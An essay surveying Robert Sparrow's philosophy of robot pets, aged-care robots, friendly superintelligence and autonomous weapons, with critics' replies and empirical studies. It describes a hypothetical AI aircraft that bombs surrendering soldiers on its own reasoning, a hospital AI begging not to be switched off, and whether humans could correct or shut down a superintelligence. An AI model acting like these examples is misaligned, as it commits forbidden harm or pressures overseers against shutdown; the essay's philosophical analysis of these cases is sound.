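# Robert Sparrow's robot ethics: robot pets, aged-care robots and killer robots

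## Is it wrong to give a lonely person a robot pet?

Robert Sparrow is a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne. Robot ethicists still debate the arguments in three of his papers. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) is about robot pets. *In the hands of machines?* (2006), which he wrote with the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, is about robots that look after older people. *Killer robots* (2007) is about weapons that choose their own targets.

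Sparrow wrote the 2002 paper in response to AIBO, a Sony robot dog that could walk, chase a ball and answer to its name. Sony had sold about 90,000 of them by then. Sparrow suspected that most buyers just wanted a cool gadget, but he quotes advertising that presented AIBO as having "real emotions and instincts" and not as a toy. He began work on the paper after noticing how often journalists and roboticists suggested that such machines could keep lonely old people company. He criticizes robot companions, which he defines as robots whose makers want people to relate to them as pets, friends or carers, and not only to use them as tools or toys.

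### The case against the robot dog

Sparrow starts with the medical and social benefits of real pets. Stroking a pet relaxes most people and lowers their blood pressure, and some studies find less loneliness and depression among pet owners. A dog also needs walking and gives strangers something to talk about. Sparrow concedes that a robot could also start conversations, and that one with warm fur might even relax people.

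He thinks a robot pet can't provide the more important goods. A dog and its owner can share a walk because the dog experiences it too. A dog also needs food and attention and sometimes misbehaves, and its owner arranges the day around it and feels wanted. Because a dog can suffer, its owner can be kind or cruel to it. Running into a burning house may be brave if it is to save a dog, but it is foolhardy if it is to save a bank passbook. Sparrow also holds that animals have virtues of their own, and that a dog can really be loyal. Many scientists and philosophers would reject that claim, but the case against robot pets doesn't depend on it.

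AIBO had six programmed "emotions", which it displayed with its eyes, tail and movements. Sparrow calls it a simulacrum, by which he means something that imitates feeling or personality but has neither. It has no experiences to share, and nobody can be generous to it, any more than to a tree. Its designers can program it to sulk when its owner neglects it, but then it loses the convenience that was supposed to be its advantage over a dog. Its demands are also not very serious if the owner can switch it off.

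Sparrow allows that a good enough imitation could make its owner feel everything a dog owner feels, including grief when the machine "dies". But he argues that the worth of a feeling depends on its object. Nobody thinks that a person who falls romantically in love with an animal has gained one of the goods of life, however nice it feels. In his view, the feelings appropriate to a robot are those appropriate to a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. He calls anything beyond that sentimentality, by which he means emotion directed at an object that does not merit it, and considers it "morally deplorable".

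Much of Sparrow's argument depends on a claim about what owners believe. Because affection for a pet runs both ways, he thinks people can love a robot dog as they would a real one only if they believe that it loves them back and that it is really happy when it frolics at the door. Few owners would say they believe this, but Sparrow answers that those who know the robot is a machine and still report loving it like a dog must hold the false belief subconsciously.

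Sparrow finds little fault with the owner. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately, but he calls it a weak duty and accepts that some self-deception does people good. The duty applies when the delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship, and even then he thinks "foolish" may be a better word than "unethical". He is harder on the maker. A company that imitates an animal so that people will bond with the imitation encourages the delusion and takes part in it. Selling the robot may be wrong even if the company doesn't intend people to form these attachments, as long as it can foresee that they will.

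Sparrow uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a happy life made only of illusions, to show what is wrong with substitutes of this kind. Suppose we connect our aged grandparents to one. They are overjoyed to find themselves at the centre of a lively social set, with soirees, ballroom dances and skiing trips, but they are actually lying in a drab nursing home room and hardly see anyone. Sparrow expects that few readers will find this permissible, even if the grandparents learn the truth and choose to stay connected. He adds in a footnote that anyone who cares only about contentment could give people opiates instead of expensive robots.

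Sparrow's example is a good one, but it proves less about robot dogs than it seems to. The machine takes up the grandparents' whole lives, while an AIBO takes up an hour of the day and its owner knows it is a robot. We are probably repelled largely by the drab room and the absent family, but someone can own a robot dog in a pleasant home and have children who visit every Sunday. Sparrow has an intuition about the grandparents who knowingly stay connected, but he offers little argument for it.

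Sparrow accepts giving an aging relative a robot dog as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. If the relative starts to treat it as a pet, he thinks the giver has done them a disservice, and has wronged them if the giver hoped for or foresaw this. Many AIBO owners came to describe their robots as beloved pets, even as members of the family, so a giver today should expect this attachment. The exemption is therefore narrower than it sounds, and it will cover fewer gifts as robots improve.

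Sparrow's argument also would not apply to a robot that had a real personality. In that case, he says, there would presumably be nothing wrong with befriending it. He discusses elsewhere what a machine would need to count as a person.

Four years later, Sparrow and Sparrow focused more on the owner's interests than on the owner's duties. They still consider it a minor moral failing to believe falsely that a robot cares about you, but their main complaint is that illusions do not give people what they want. Most people want to be loved and to have friends, not merely to believe that they are loved and have friends. Someone who mistakes a robot for a friend is badly placed to fulfill that wish because they do not know it is unfulfilled. The deception therefore harms them, even if it is pleasant. Deceiving people to make them happy also treats them as objects to manipulate, which violates Kant's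 principle that we must respect others as ends in themselves.

This version is better because it treats the lonely person as wronged, whereas a duty to oneself puts them at fault. The Sparrows also admit that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad, and that somebody might enjoy a robot without any illusions about it. They think this enjoyment would not amount to much, and compare it to an interesting view out of the window. The argument's weak point is the word "most", because somebody who would sincerely choose the comfort over the truth is not obviously harmed on this account.

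### Does affection need a false belief?

Both versions assume that the people who benefit from a robot companion are deceived about it, but Sparrow offers little evidence for this. If an owner says "I know it's a machine and I love it anyway", Sparrow attributes the love to a subconscious error. It is hard to see what an owner could say or do that would count as evidence against his claim.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disputes the step in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016), which compares the owner of a robot pet with the reader of a novel. Philosophers have long puzzled over three claims that each seem true but cannot all be true: readers feel real emotions about characters, nobody can feel an emotion about something without believing that it exists, and readers do not believe that the characters exist. People weep for Anna Karenina though they know she never existed.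 One solution is to reject the second claim and accept that we can have genuine feelings about things we merely imagine. If we can have such feelings about Anna Karenina, we should be able to have them about AIBO, and then an affectionate owner need not be deluded or even sentimental. Rodogno grants that some owners may be sentimental, but denies that sentimentality is always wrong. Paula Sweeney's *Social Robots* later developed a similar account, in which people who engage with a robot create a "fictional overlay" of wants and needs, and their attachment to it continues the relationship they already have with fiction.

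Rodogno seems right that affection for a robot does not prove a false belief about it, but the comparison with fiction may not cover everything that people get from robots. A reader who cries over Anna Karenina does not suppose that Anna would cry over the reader. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, describes an old woman whose son has chosen not to see her any more. The woman strokes Paro, a furry robot seal made for therapy with older people, and tells it that it is sad and that things are tough out there, trying to comfort herself by comforting it. Turkle says that the woman felt understood, and that Paro "understood nothing". Feeling understood by the seal is much closer to a belief about it than feeling fond of it is. The fiction defence therefore works rather well for loving a robot but rather badly for feeling loved by one, which is what the 2006 paper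 is mostly about.

Gengen Kusano (2022) points out another difference between robots and novels in *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, a Japanese paper on robots and the philosophy of fiction. However absorbed people are in a novel or film, the page or screen keeps the story separate from the world around them and lets them return to that world. A robot, by contrast, moves about in the same room as its owner. It will sometimes interrupt the owner's absorption by malfunctioning or by repeating a routine until it is boring, but nothing guarantees that. Kusano also doubts that owners think of themselves as playing a game of make-believe, which some versions of the fiction view require. Both that and Sparrow's claim about subconscious beliefs are questions for psychologists.

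In *Robots and reality* (2012), Russell Blackford accepts Sparrow's premise that there is something seriously defective in a life lived in ignorance of important truths, but adds that people may need some misapprehension to stay healthy and get anything done. Some owners may half-believe in their robot dogs. Blackford thinks this resembles the minor sentimentality people indulge in every day, and that a decent commitment to truth can tolerate it. Sparrow himself calls the duty weak, so the two are fairly close on the principle. They disagree about how bad it is to waste affection on a robot, which presumably depends on how much affection it is and what else the person could have done with it.

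The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count a robot as deceptive only if someone intentionally creates the false belief that it is a real human or animal, and few people take Paro for a live seal. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, reply in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020) that we should look at the person who ends up with the false belief. They give the example of the viceroy butterfly, which birds avoid because it looks like an inedible species, though no butterfly planned this. They also mention the ordinary baby dolls, made as children's toys, that carers give to people with dementia. Some patients take the dolls for real babies, try to feed them, and give up their own beds so that the doll can sleep well. On this view, a robot deceives if it leaves someone thinking that it feels or cares, whatever its makers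 intended.

This supports Sparrow's charge against makers who merely foresee the delusion. But the Sharkeys disagree with him about what makes deception wrong. They think it depends on the likely effects on individuals and society. They worry that an older person might neglect human friends for the robot, fret about its welfare, or confide in it without knowing where the information goes, and that relatives might visit less because the person has a robot for company. Van Maris and colleagues, in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, add that users who think a robot has emotions may put its well-being ahead of their own. If none of this happens and the person is calmer, the Sharkeys have no clear objection left, though Sparrow still does.

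### What trials of Paro can settle

Most of the better evidence comes from studies of Paro. In a 2013 trial that the Sharkeys cite in its favour, Hayley Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care facility to either the home's normal activities or sessions with the seal twice a week for twelve weeks. Loneliness scores fell in the Paro group relative to the others. More residents also joined in conversation about the robot than about the resident dog, which is the benefit that Sparrow had conceded.

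In a much larger Queensland trial, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues randomised 28 care facilities, with 415 residents who had dementia, to Paro, to a plush toy that looked the same but did nothing, or to usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal or the toy to themselves for fifteen minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. On video, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, though scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups. Paro's only clear advantage over the plush toy was that residents looked at it and talked to it more.

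Sparrow wrote in 2002 that contact with a robot pet "will not increase the well-being" of an isolated older person. As a prediction about loneliness scores, this looks wrong, at least in the Auckland trial, though that had only 40 participants. But Sparrow had already granted that an imitation might produce all the pleasant feelings. He claimed that such feelings do not count towards well-being if they rest on an illusion, and no mood questionnaire can test that claim. The Sparrows also wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. The trials are only weak evidence against this, because their sessions were short and many participants had dementia.

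The plush toy is the most interesting part for the philosophical argument because it imitates feeling no more than a teddy bear does. If it improves mood about as well as Paro, then much of the good in a robot seal may come from having something soft to hold, and the simulated responses that Sparrow objects to may mainly attract attention. That would weaken the excuse that lonely people need the illusion. Neither trial established whether the residents who benefited most were the ones who thought the seal cared about them. Researchers could ask residents this in a new trial to test the claim that the benefits depend on delusion, which is the part of Sparrow's case most open to evidence.

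### Kindness to a machine

In 2002 Sparrow was unsure whether a person could show real patience with a robot, and denied that anyone could show it kindness. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, considers an intuition that seems to conflict with that denial. When Boston Dynamics released a video of a man kicking its robot dog Spot to show how well it kept its balance, many viewers commented that this was cruel. Sparrow has some sympathy with them. He asks the reader to imagine a man who flies into a rage and beats a lifelike robot dog to "death" with a baseball bat, or one who is polite to his white robot butler and swears at the black one. Most people would think badly of both men, although no robot feels anything. Yet Sparrow has no inclination to admire someone who pats a robot dog every day and gives it treats. The puzzle is why cruelty to a robot should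 reflect on a person's character if kindness to one does not.

One familiar explanation of why cruelty to robots is wrong is that it leads to cruelty to people and animals. Sparrow does not rely on this, because researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games and films have any such effect and are no closer to agreeing. He relies on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they reveal. Someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot already has a cruel disposition. Kindness aims at somebody's good, so it also requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works and who can benefit from what you do. Trying to help when nobody could benefit is much less good than actually helping, although a failed attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder. A person with practical wisdom would know that AIBO does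 not benefit from being patted.

Sparrow allows some exceptions. Someone who winces when they see a man kick a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs. And if a person reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal, their kindness to it might be genuine. Sparrow does not apply the second exception to dementia, but one could. If a woman with dementia takes Paro for a live seal and looks after it tenderly, it would be harsh to call her tenderness worthless.

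Sparrow now holds that "kind" behaviour towards a robot is morally neutral at best, which is milder in tone than "deplorable" but still allows that it could be worse than neutral. His argument still depends on the old premise, because he discounts the kindness on the grounds that the owner has mistaken a representation for the real thing or substituted one for the other. Rodogno's reader of novels does neither. In a direct reply, *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) asks how much illusion it takes before virtue becomes impossible. Sparrow also admits that he has not tested how many people share his intuitions, beyond presenting them at conferences and seminars.

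His most recent work on loneliness is more practical. In *Digital humans to combat loneliness and social isolation*, Jecker, Sparrow, Lederman and Ho (2024) weigh the arguments for and against offering lonely people companionship from computer-generated characters that look and talk like people. They defend public health policies to deal with the dangers, rather than a ban. These dangers include that the characters will replace human company, that the relationships will be inferior, and that companies will misuse what people tell the characters. This position is milder than calling the whole project unethical, but it is weak evidence that Sparrow has changed his mind, since the paper has four authors and the first, Nancy Jecker, had earlier argued in favour of sociable robots for older adults. The worry about inferior relationships is recognisably the one from 2002, though it is now presented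 as a risk for policy to manage.

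## Would robot carers be good for older people?

In 2006, Sparrow and Sparrow also objected that care robots would take away much of the human company that frail older people still have. This objection would hold even if nobody mistook a machine for a friend.

Many roboticists at the time were presenting their work as the answer to ageing populations. In Australia, people over 65 made up 13% of the population in 2001, and forecasters expected that share to reach 24.5% by 2042. For each job that roboticists had in mind for their machines, Sparrow and Sparrow asked whether a robot would do it better than simpler equipment, and what the older person would lose if a robot did it.

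### From lifting to cleaning

The Sparrows were most dismissive of the robot butler, which would fetch drinks, help people wash and lift them out of bed. The robots of 2006 could not reliably find their way around a house, let alone handle the things in it. A robot strong enough to lift a person could also crush them, and hospitals already had hoists. The Sparrows thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that robots would play a significant part in this work in the near-to-medium future.

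Alarm pendants and cameras already existed for monitoring older people. A robot might improve on them if it could move around the home or detect without human help that somebody was in distress, but the Sparrows expected software connected to worn or implanted medical sensors to do this more efficiently. They accepted that a machine might be better than a string of unwelcome visitors, but worried that people who could check on an older person remotely would let the relationship lapse.

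They rejected robot companions outright, mainly because of the deception. Cleaning seemed more plausible to them, and they thought robots might be able to do it within two decades, although older people's homes are often full of treasured clutter and a frail person can easily trip over a robot vacuum cleaner.

The Sparrows did not want robots to take over the cleaning. The people who clean for, wash and feed a frail person are often the only people that person regularly sees. Older Australians who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking hours by themselves. A cleaner gives the resident somebody to talk to, and listens when they say where the armchair should go. The Sparrows call this "recognition", meaning that another person gives your wishes moral weight. A robot could move the armchair too, but the Sparrows doubt that this would give the resident a sense of control over their life,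 because nobody would have taken any notice of them.

This is the most original part of the paper, and it is plausible for people who have little say over anything else. It is less convincing as a general claim about control, because few people feel less in charge of their laundry when a machine does it.

### Why managers would cut staff

The Sparrows doubted that robots would save money any time soon. Aged-care workers earned very little, and their wages covered their food, their travel to work and the raising of the next generation of workers. If robots did become cheap enough, a home could either keep its staff and offer better care, or look after the same residents with fewer people. The Sparrows thought that homes would inevitably cut staff, whatever the designers intended. Staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, which had little scope to raise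 more from subsidies and fees. The Sparrows did not object to robots that helped staff lift residents or carry meal trays, as long as nobody's hours were cut, but they suspected that hours usually would be.

Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, added that roboticists are inconsistent when they ask for funding because there will be too few carers, but say that robots will only help the existing carers. Robots that only did that would not make up the shortage. This is a good debating point but a bit hasty, because a robot that does a job nobody has applied for does not deprive any resident of a carer. Sparrow answers that the money could have gone on higher wages, which would presumably have attracted some applicants.

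### Asking older people

The Sparrows thought older people should settle the matter through a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a representative sample of people get plenty of time and access to experts before voting. Here the experts would include roboticists and their critics. The organisers should offer real alternatives to robots, such as more expensive human care, fewer hours of human care, or a shift in public spending, and must not ask older people whether they would prefer a robot to nobody. The Sparrows wanted the same test for research funding. They predicted that a poll would reject most of the proposed roles, and challenged roboticists to hold one.

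Researchers have at least asked older people about care robots. Heather Draper, Tom Sorell and colleagues held 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands, but focus groups are not representative samples and do not end in a vote between policies. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Japanese government's 2015 Robot Strategy aimed to raise from 60% to 80% the share of people who want a robot's help when caring for someone. The government was thus trying to change public opinion, which is roughly the reverse of what the Sparrows had in mind.

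A proper poll would be well worth holding, but the Sparrows might not be able to accept every result. If well-informed older people voted for robot companions, the Sparrows would have to drop their objection or say that the voters were mistaken about their own good. By 2015, Sparrow was willing to say that people can be mistaken about this.

### Could happy residents still be badly off?

The 2015 paper opens with a visit to an imaginary nursing home near Monash University. The building has screens showing famous parks and gardens instead of windows. Beds turn the residents over, wheelchairs drive them to lunch, and a machine that is a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Doctors in an Indian call centre treat them through a robot. The residents laugh and chat with their robot companions and seem happy, though nobody from outside has entered the building for five years.

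Sparrow thinks this is a dystopia even though the residents are happy. Nobody would call it good care to keep people in continuous ecstasy on a morphine drip. Getting what they want does not seem enough to make people's lives go well either, because some wants seem worthless, such as wanting nothing except a large collection of bottle tops, and people in miserable conditions learn to want less. Sparrow therefore favours an objective list theory of well-being, which holds that certain things, typically including health and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

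He argues that any plausible list must also include recognition and respect, which he now separates. Recognition comes from relationships in which others acknowledge us as particular people and valued members of a community, as when an official is courteous to us. Respect means that our aims count equally with everyone else's, as when we have a vote on decisions that affect us. Sparrow thinks machines can imitate these attitudes but cannot have them, because they have no inner life and do not share our vulnerability. The residents therefore lack two important goods and are worse off, even if they never notice. He believes this holds even for people with severe dementia.

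The argument is harder to dismiss than the one about robot pets because it does not require anyone to be deceived. But, like the experience machine, it relies on an extreme case. Most people who value human contact at all will condemn a home that has had no visitors for five years, but that does not show that residents are worse off when robots clean the floors and nurses still visit. Sparrow does not say how much recognition people need, or whether the fifth hour of company in a day matters as much as the first.

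He also concedes that human carers in today's care homes are often stressed and sometimes rude. He is right that we at least regard this as a moral failing, but that is not much comfort to the resident.

### The case for robot carers

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher questioned whether a care home run by robots would clearly be a dystopia. He thought that robots could in principle have minds, in which case the Sparrows would presumably withdraw their objection. More controversially, he argued that we only ever know other people's minds through their behaviour, so a robot that behaved exactly like a good carer could do a carer's job. This argument seems to confuse how we can tell that somebody cares about us with whether they do. Danaher accepted that robots were unlikely to match human carers in the near future, but claimed that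 they would often complement human relationships. As the Sparrows argued, that depends largely on what managers do with the time that robots save.

Danaher also suggests that automation could free care workers from dehumanising jobs, in response to Mark Coeckelbergh's fear that modern health care treats carers and patients as parts of a production line. Coeckelbergh is no enthusiast for robots either, but he disagrees with the Sparrows about what is wrong with them. In *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care* (2015), he objects that the Sparrows assume the old people of the future will be like those of today. People who have lived with computers all their lives may demand them in their care homes. Coeckelbergh would look for disengagement, in which technology leaves people with fewer skills and less contact with the people and things around them. Some robots might cause this,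 while others might get residents talking to each other.

He noted in 2015 that people in their sixties were fairly comfortable online. They are now in their seventies and early eighties, so we should soon find out whether he was right about what they want. Sparrow could reply that people get used to things that are not good for them. Someone who has grown up with robots may find a robot carer less strange, but the robot will be no better at giving recognition.

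Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, defend robots for frail people who live at home and can still make their own decisions. They worked on a European project to adapt Care-O-bot, a robot that fetches things, learns its user's routine and reminds them of appointments. They put the user's autonomy ahead of even safety and social contact. They argue that older people are still adults, and that because we let forgetful younger people run their own lives and make their own mistakes, we should let forgetful older people do the same. They would generally prefer a sensor that tells the householder about an overflowing bath to one that alerts a call centre.

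They concede that technology in the home sometimes means fewer visits from carers. They also concede that, once we count the cost, a humanoid robot may be no better than cheaper gadgets, perhaps combined with a simple companion robot.

Sorell and Draper disagree with the Sparrows about what it takes to be in control of your life. Sorell and Draper think you are in control if you make your own choices and can act on them, while the Sparrows think another person has to take your choices seriously. The Sparrows may well be right about the armchair, but they are less convincing about going to the toilet, because most people would be glad not to have to ask another person for help.

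Sparrow partly accepts this. In 2015 he allowed that people might prefer a robot to bathe or dress them, because needing another person's help is embarrassing, or might accept one so that they could stay in their own homes. He calls this the most plausible argument for care robots. But he argues that these people would still lose recognition, and that they can only choose between the options they have. If governments spend their money on robots, older people may have to choose between a robot and nothing. Engineers and officials will also have made many of the choices when they designed the machine, often with little input from the isolated people who will use it.

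The point about options is a good one. If somebody accepts a robot because they would otherwise go unwashed, we cannot tell from that whether they would have preferred a well-paid carer with plenty of time. But the point does not apply to someone who would rather be bathed by a robot than by even the kindest carer.

### What happened in Japan

Japan has tried care robots on a larger scale than other countries, so it is the best place to check the prediction about staff. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, 26% of which used some kind of robot. A simple comparison between homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that buy robots may, for example, find it harder to hire. The economists therefore based their analysis on differences in how many robots prefectures planned to subsidise, which apparently had little to do with staffing. They estimate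 that robots led homes to employ about 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The whole increase was in workers on flexible contracts, many of them part-time.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. The subsidies were typically at most about $1,000 per robot, and in the simple comparison homes with robots had only about 4% more care workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey also counted workers, not hours. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two part-timers, it has more staff but its residents may get no more care. Eggleston and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether hours of care per resident went up or down. In an earlier version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. They took this as a sign that the work had become easier, though someone who shares Sparrow's worry about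 low pay might read it differently.

Later surveys also linked robots to higher staffing, though the difference was smaller. Summarising surveys from 2020 and 2022 for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that homes with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3% more caregiving staff. Homes that adopted more robots also lost fewer workers, used restraints less and had fewer bed sores, although residents fell more often in homes with robots that helped them move about. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) adds that care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, as the roboticists had hoped. These are correlations, and they may arise because well-run homes buy more robots.

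Still, the Sparrows said that replacement was inevitable, and these studies show no sign of it. Their defenders could reply that replacement was less likely in Japan, because all of the homes in the 2017 study were non-profits and the country has a severe shortage of care workers. A manager who can't fill vacancies has little reason to cut posts. The law also requires at least one carer or nurse for every three residents, but this probably explains little, since the average home had more than twice that. Data from for-profit homes in Australia would be a fairer test. But Sparrow also predicted that charities would have to make similar cuts to compete, and the Japanese non-profits have not done so so far.

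The number of staff is also only a rough measure of human contact, which is what the Sparrows cared about. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they now visited residents' rooms less often. Some of those visits may only have disturbed people's sleep, but the Sparrows predicted this kind of loss, and it would not appear in staffing figures.

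The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out a lifting robot called Hug, a humanoid robot called Pepper, and Paro during his stay. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with Jason Danely, Wright recalls that over 80% of the care workers had back pain but that they still rejected Hug. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the robots, which left less time for residents. The home did later adopt robot vacuum cleaners, because the care workers disliked doing the floors.

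This was only one home, but what happened there doesn't fit the engineers' hopes or the Sparrows' fears very well. The robots got in the way of human contact without replacing anybody. The one machine staff welcomed was a robot cleaner, which the Sparrows had thought would leave residents with less company. Where care workers clean the floors themselves, a robot cleaner may give them more time to talk with residents.

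Wright's story about Hug is mostly about what the staff thought. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, praises Wright's book but adds perspectives from disabled people, since care home residents tend to be disabled. A carer may find it disrespectful to lift someone by machine, while the resident might prefer that to being lifted by a tired person with a bad back.

Care robots are now relatively common in Japan, according to Eggleston and colleagues, but most other countries have only experimented with them. The Sparrows' technical forecasts were mixed. They were too pessimistic about lifting. By 2017, 7.7% of the Japanese care homes had robots for moving residents, though many of these were devices that the carer wears. There is still no robot butler. The Sparrows were about right on cleaning and most clearly wrong about conversation. They thought robots would need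 better bodies as well as better behaviour to engage anyone for more than a few weeks, but some people now talk for months to chatbots, which have no bodies.

### Doctors and superintelligent machines

Sparrow has since made similar arguments about other machines. In *High Hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2020), Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley respond to the cardiologist Eric Topol, who hopes AI will take over routine work and give doctors more time for their patients. Sparrow and Hatherley expect economic pressure to use up the time saved, as the Sparrows expected in aged care.

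*Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) is about a superintelligent machine that wishes us well. Sparrow borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that you are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is unfree for this reason. A friendly superintelligence would have this power over all of us, so we would be something like its pets. Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to such a machine, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

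One objection is that Pettit does not regard all power as domination. A government can interfere in our lives without dominating us if we have enough control over how it interferes. If people could reliably correct a superintelligence or switch it off, it might be very powerful without being our master. Sparrow's conclusion therefore depends on whether we could keep such control over something much cleverer than us.

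## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime?

Philosophers usually separate the question of whether a war is just from the question of whether it is fought justly. *Jus in bello* is the part of just war theory that addresses the second question. One of its rules, distinction, allows armies to attack only legitimate military targets, which exclude civilians and soldiers who have surrendered.

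In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should blame if a machine breaks these rules. He wrote the paper, which is about autonomous weapon systems (AWS) that identify and choose their targets without human oversight, when the US Army was planning what the press called a "robot army". In his main example, an AI-directed aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. This would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread the scene, but has reasons for the bombing, though bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers.

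Sparrow's argument against using such weapons runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an AWS chooses whom to kill, the only candidates are its designers, the officer who sent it and the machine itself.
3. We cannot fairly hold the designers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the choice.
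4. We cannot fairly hold the officer responsible, because the officer's orders did not determine the choice.
5. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Therefore, an army may not use an AWS.

Sparrow has in mind machines that learn from experience and act on something like their own beliefs and desires. He leaves open how close any real weapon could come to that. Armies use the word "autonomous" more broadly, but he thinks a cruise missile that finds its own way to a target raises no new problem.

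### Why somebody must answer for the dead

Sparrow gives two reasons for his first premise. The first is that the least respect we owe our enemies is to accept responsibility for killing them. If nobody does so, we treat them "like vermin". The enemies' relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why. The second, practical reason is that rules of war only work if there are people who have to follow them, and courts could not enforce the rules if there were never anyone to prosecute.

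Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accidental death in war, which is regrettable but does not make the weapon unethical. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides who will step on one. He admits that we readily blame whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction for all the deaths it causes, but he thinks this is because the user could expect those deaths and there is nobody else we could plausibly blame. With an autonomous weapon, the user may not be able to expect the deaths, and there may be other people we could plausibly blame.

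### The programmer and the commander

If the designers of an autonomous aircraft were careless, we can blame them for its war crimes. But they may have warned the army that it sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. They also built it to learn, and the more it learns from its surroundings, the less its choices reflect the original program. Sparrow compares blaming the designers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

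This is less convincing given one of his footnotes, where he says designers might well give an AWS objectives such as preserving their own side's strength and damaging enemy morale. If the aircraft bombed the soldiers to achieve those objectives, its designers forgot to rule out an obvious war crime, which looks like negligence. The example works only if the designers did rule it out and the aircraft somehow learned to do it anyway.

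Armies generally prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place, and has to answer for it if they do. Sparrow agrees that this would be good enough if an AWS were merely unpredictable. But armies want these weapons partly because they expect them to be more accurate than shells. An AWS differs from a shell because it chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. Sparrow argues that punishing the officer becomes less fair as more of the choice is the machine's own.

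Responsibility depends heavily on what "really chooses" means, and Sparrow concedes that this must remain "somewhat mysterious". If the aircraft does not really choose, it is just a complicated artillery shell, and the officer is responsible.

### Could we punish the aircraft?

Sparrow thinks we can hold someone responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing them. He argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered, and suffered in a way that moved us. If we punished an autonomous aircraft for a bombing and then found out that a different aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one. He does not believe that machines will ever meet this standard. If one did, it would be a person, so sending it to war would no longer be a way to avoid losing people.

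In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Hellström (2012) points out that we already sue and punish companies and accuse them of immoral behaviour. Like robots, companies presumably do not suffer. Sparrow could reply that punishing a company eventually hurts some of the people in it.

Hellström also describes experiments on whether people blame machines. In 1995, Friedman and Millett asked people about a computer that gave patients too much radiation and another that rejected qualified job applicants, and 21% of participants held the computer morally responsible. In 2006, Kim and Hinds asked people about a delivery robot that ran into problems. People blamed the robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a human for confirmation at one stage.

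Neither experiment involved weapons, and attitudes to computers have probably changed since 1995. A survey also can't establish whom we *ought* to blame. But if people put some of the blame on the aircraft, they may put less on the officers and designers, which would weaken the deterrent that Sparrow wants the rules of war to provide. Hellström suggests that designers of military robots should use this kind of research to discourage people from blaming the machine.

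### The Turing Triage Test

Sparrow had already considered, in *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), what would make a machine a person. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine intelligent if we cannot tell it from a human in a typed conversation. Sparrow imagines a hospital that has lost most of its power. The senior doctor can keep only one of two patients on life support, and the decision may haunt her for years. Later she can power only the surviving patient or the hospital's AI, which can pass Turing's test and is begging her to save it. If she switches it off, its circuits will fuse and it will never run again. Sparrow proposes that a machine has the moral standing of a person when the second decision is the same kind of dilemma as the first.

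Many philosophers think someone is a person because they have certain mental abilities, such as reasoning, self-awareness and making long-term plans. Sparrow points out that machines might one day have more of these abilities than we do, in which case the doctor would always have to save the machine. He thinks this is absurd and the theory must therefore be wrong.

Sparrow prefers an account, based on the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Raimond Gaita, that defines a person as a being for whom we can seriously feel remorse, grief and sympathy. He thinks we can only have these feelings about creatures with expressive faces and living bodies. Suppose an engineer tells us which flashing lights on a metal cabinet mean that it is in pain, then says she was reading the wrong manual. We would have no way to find out what the cabinet felt, or whether it felt anything. Sparrow believes the same doubt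 would arise about a lifelike android once we learned that somebody had built it.

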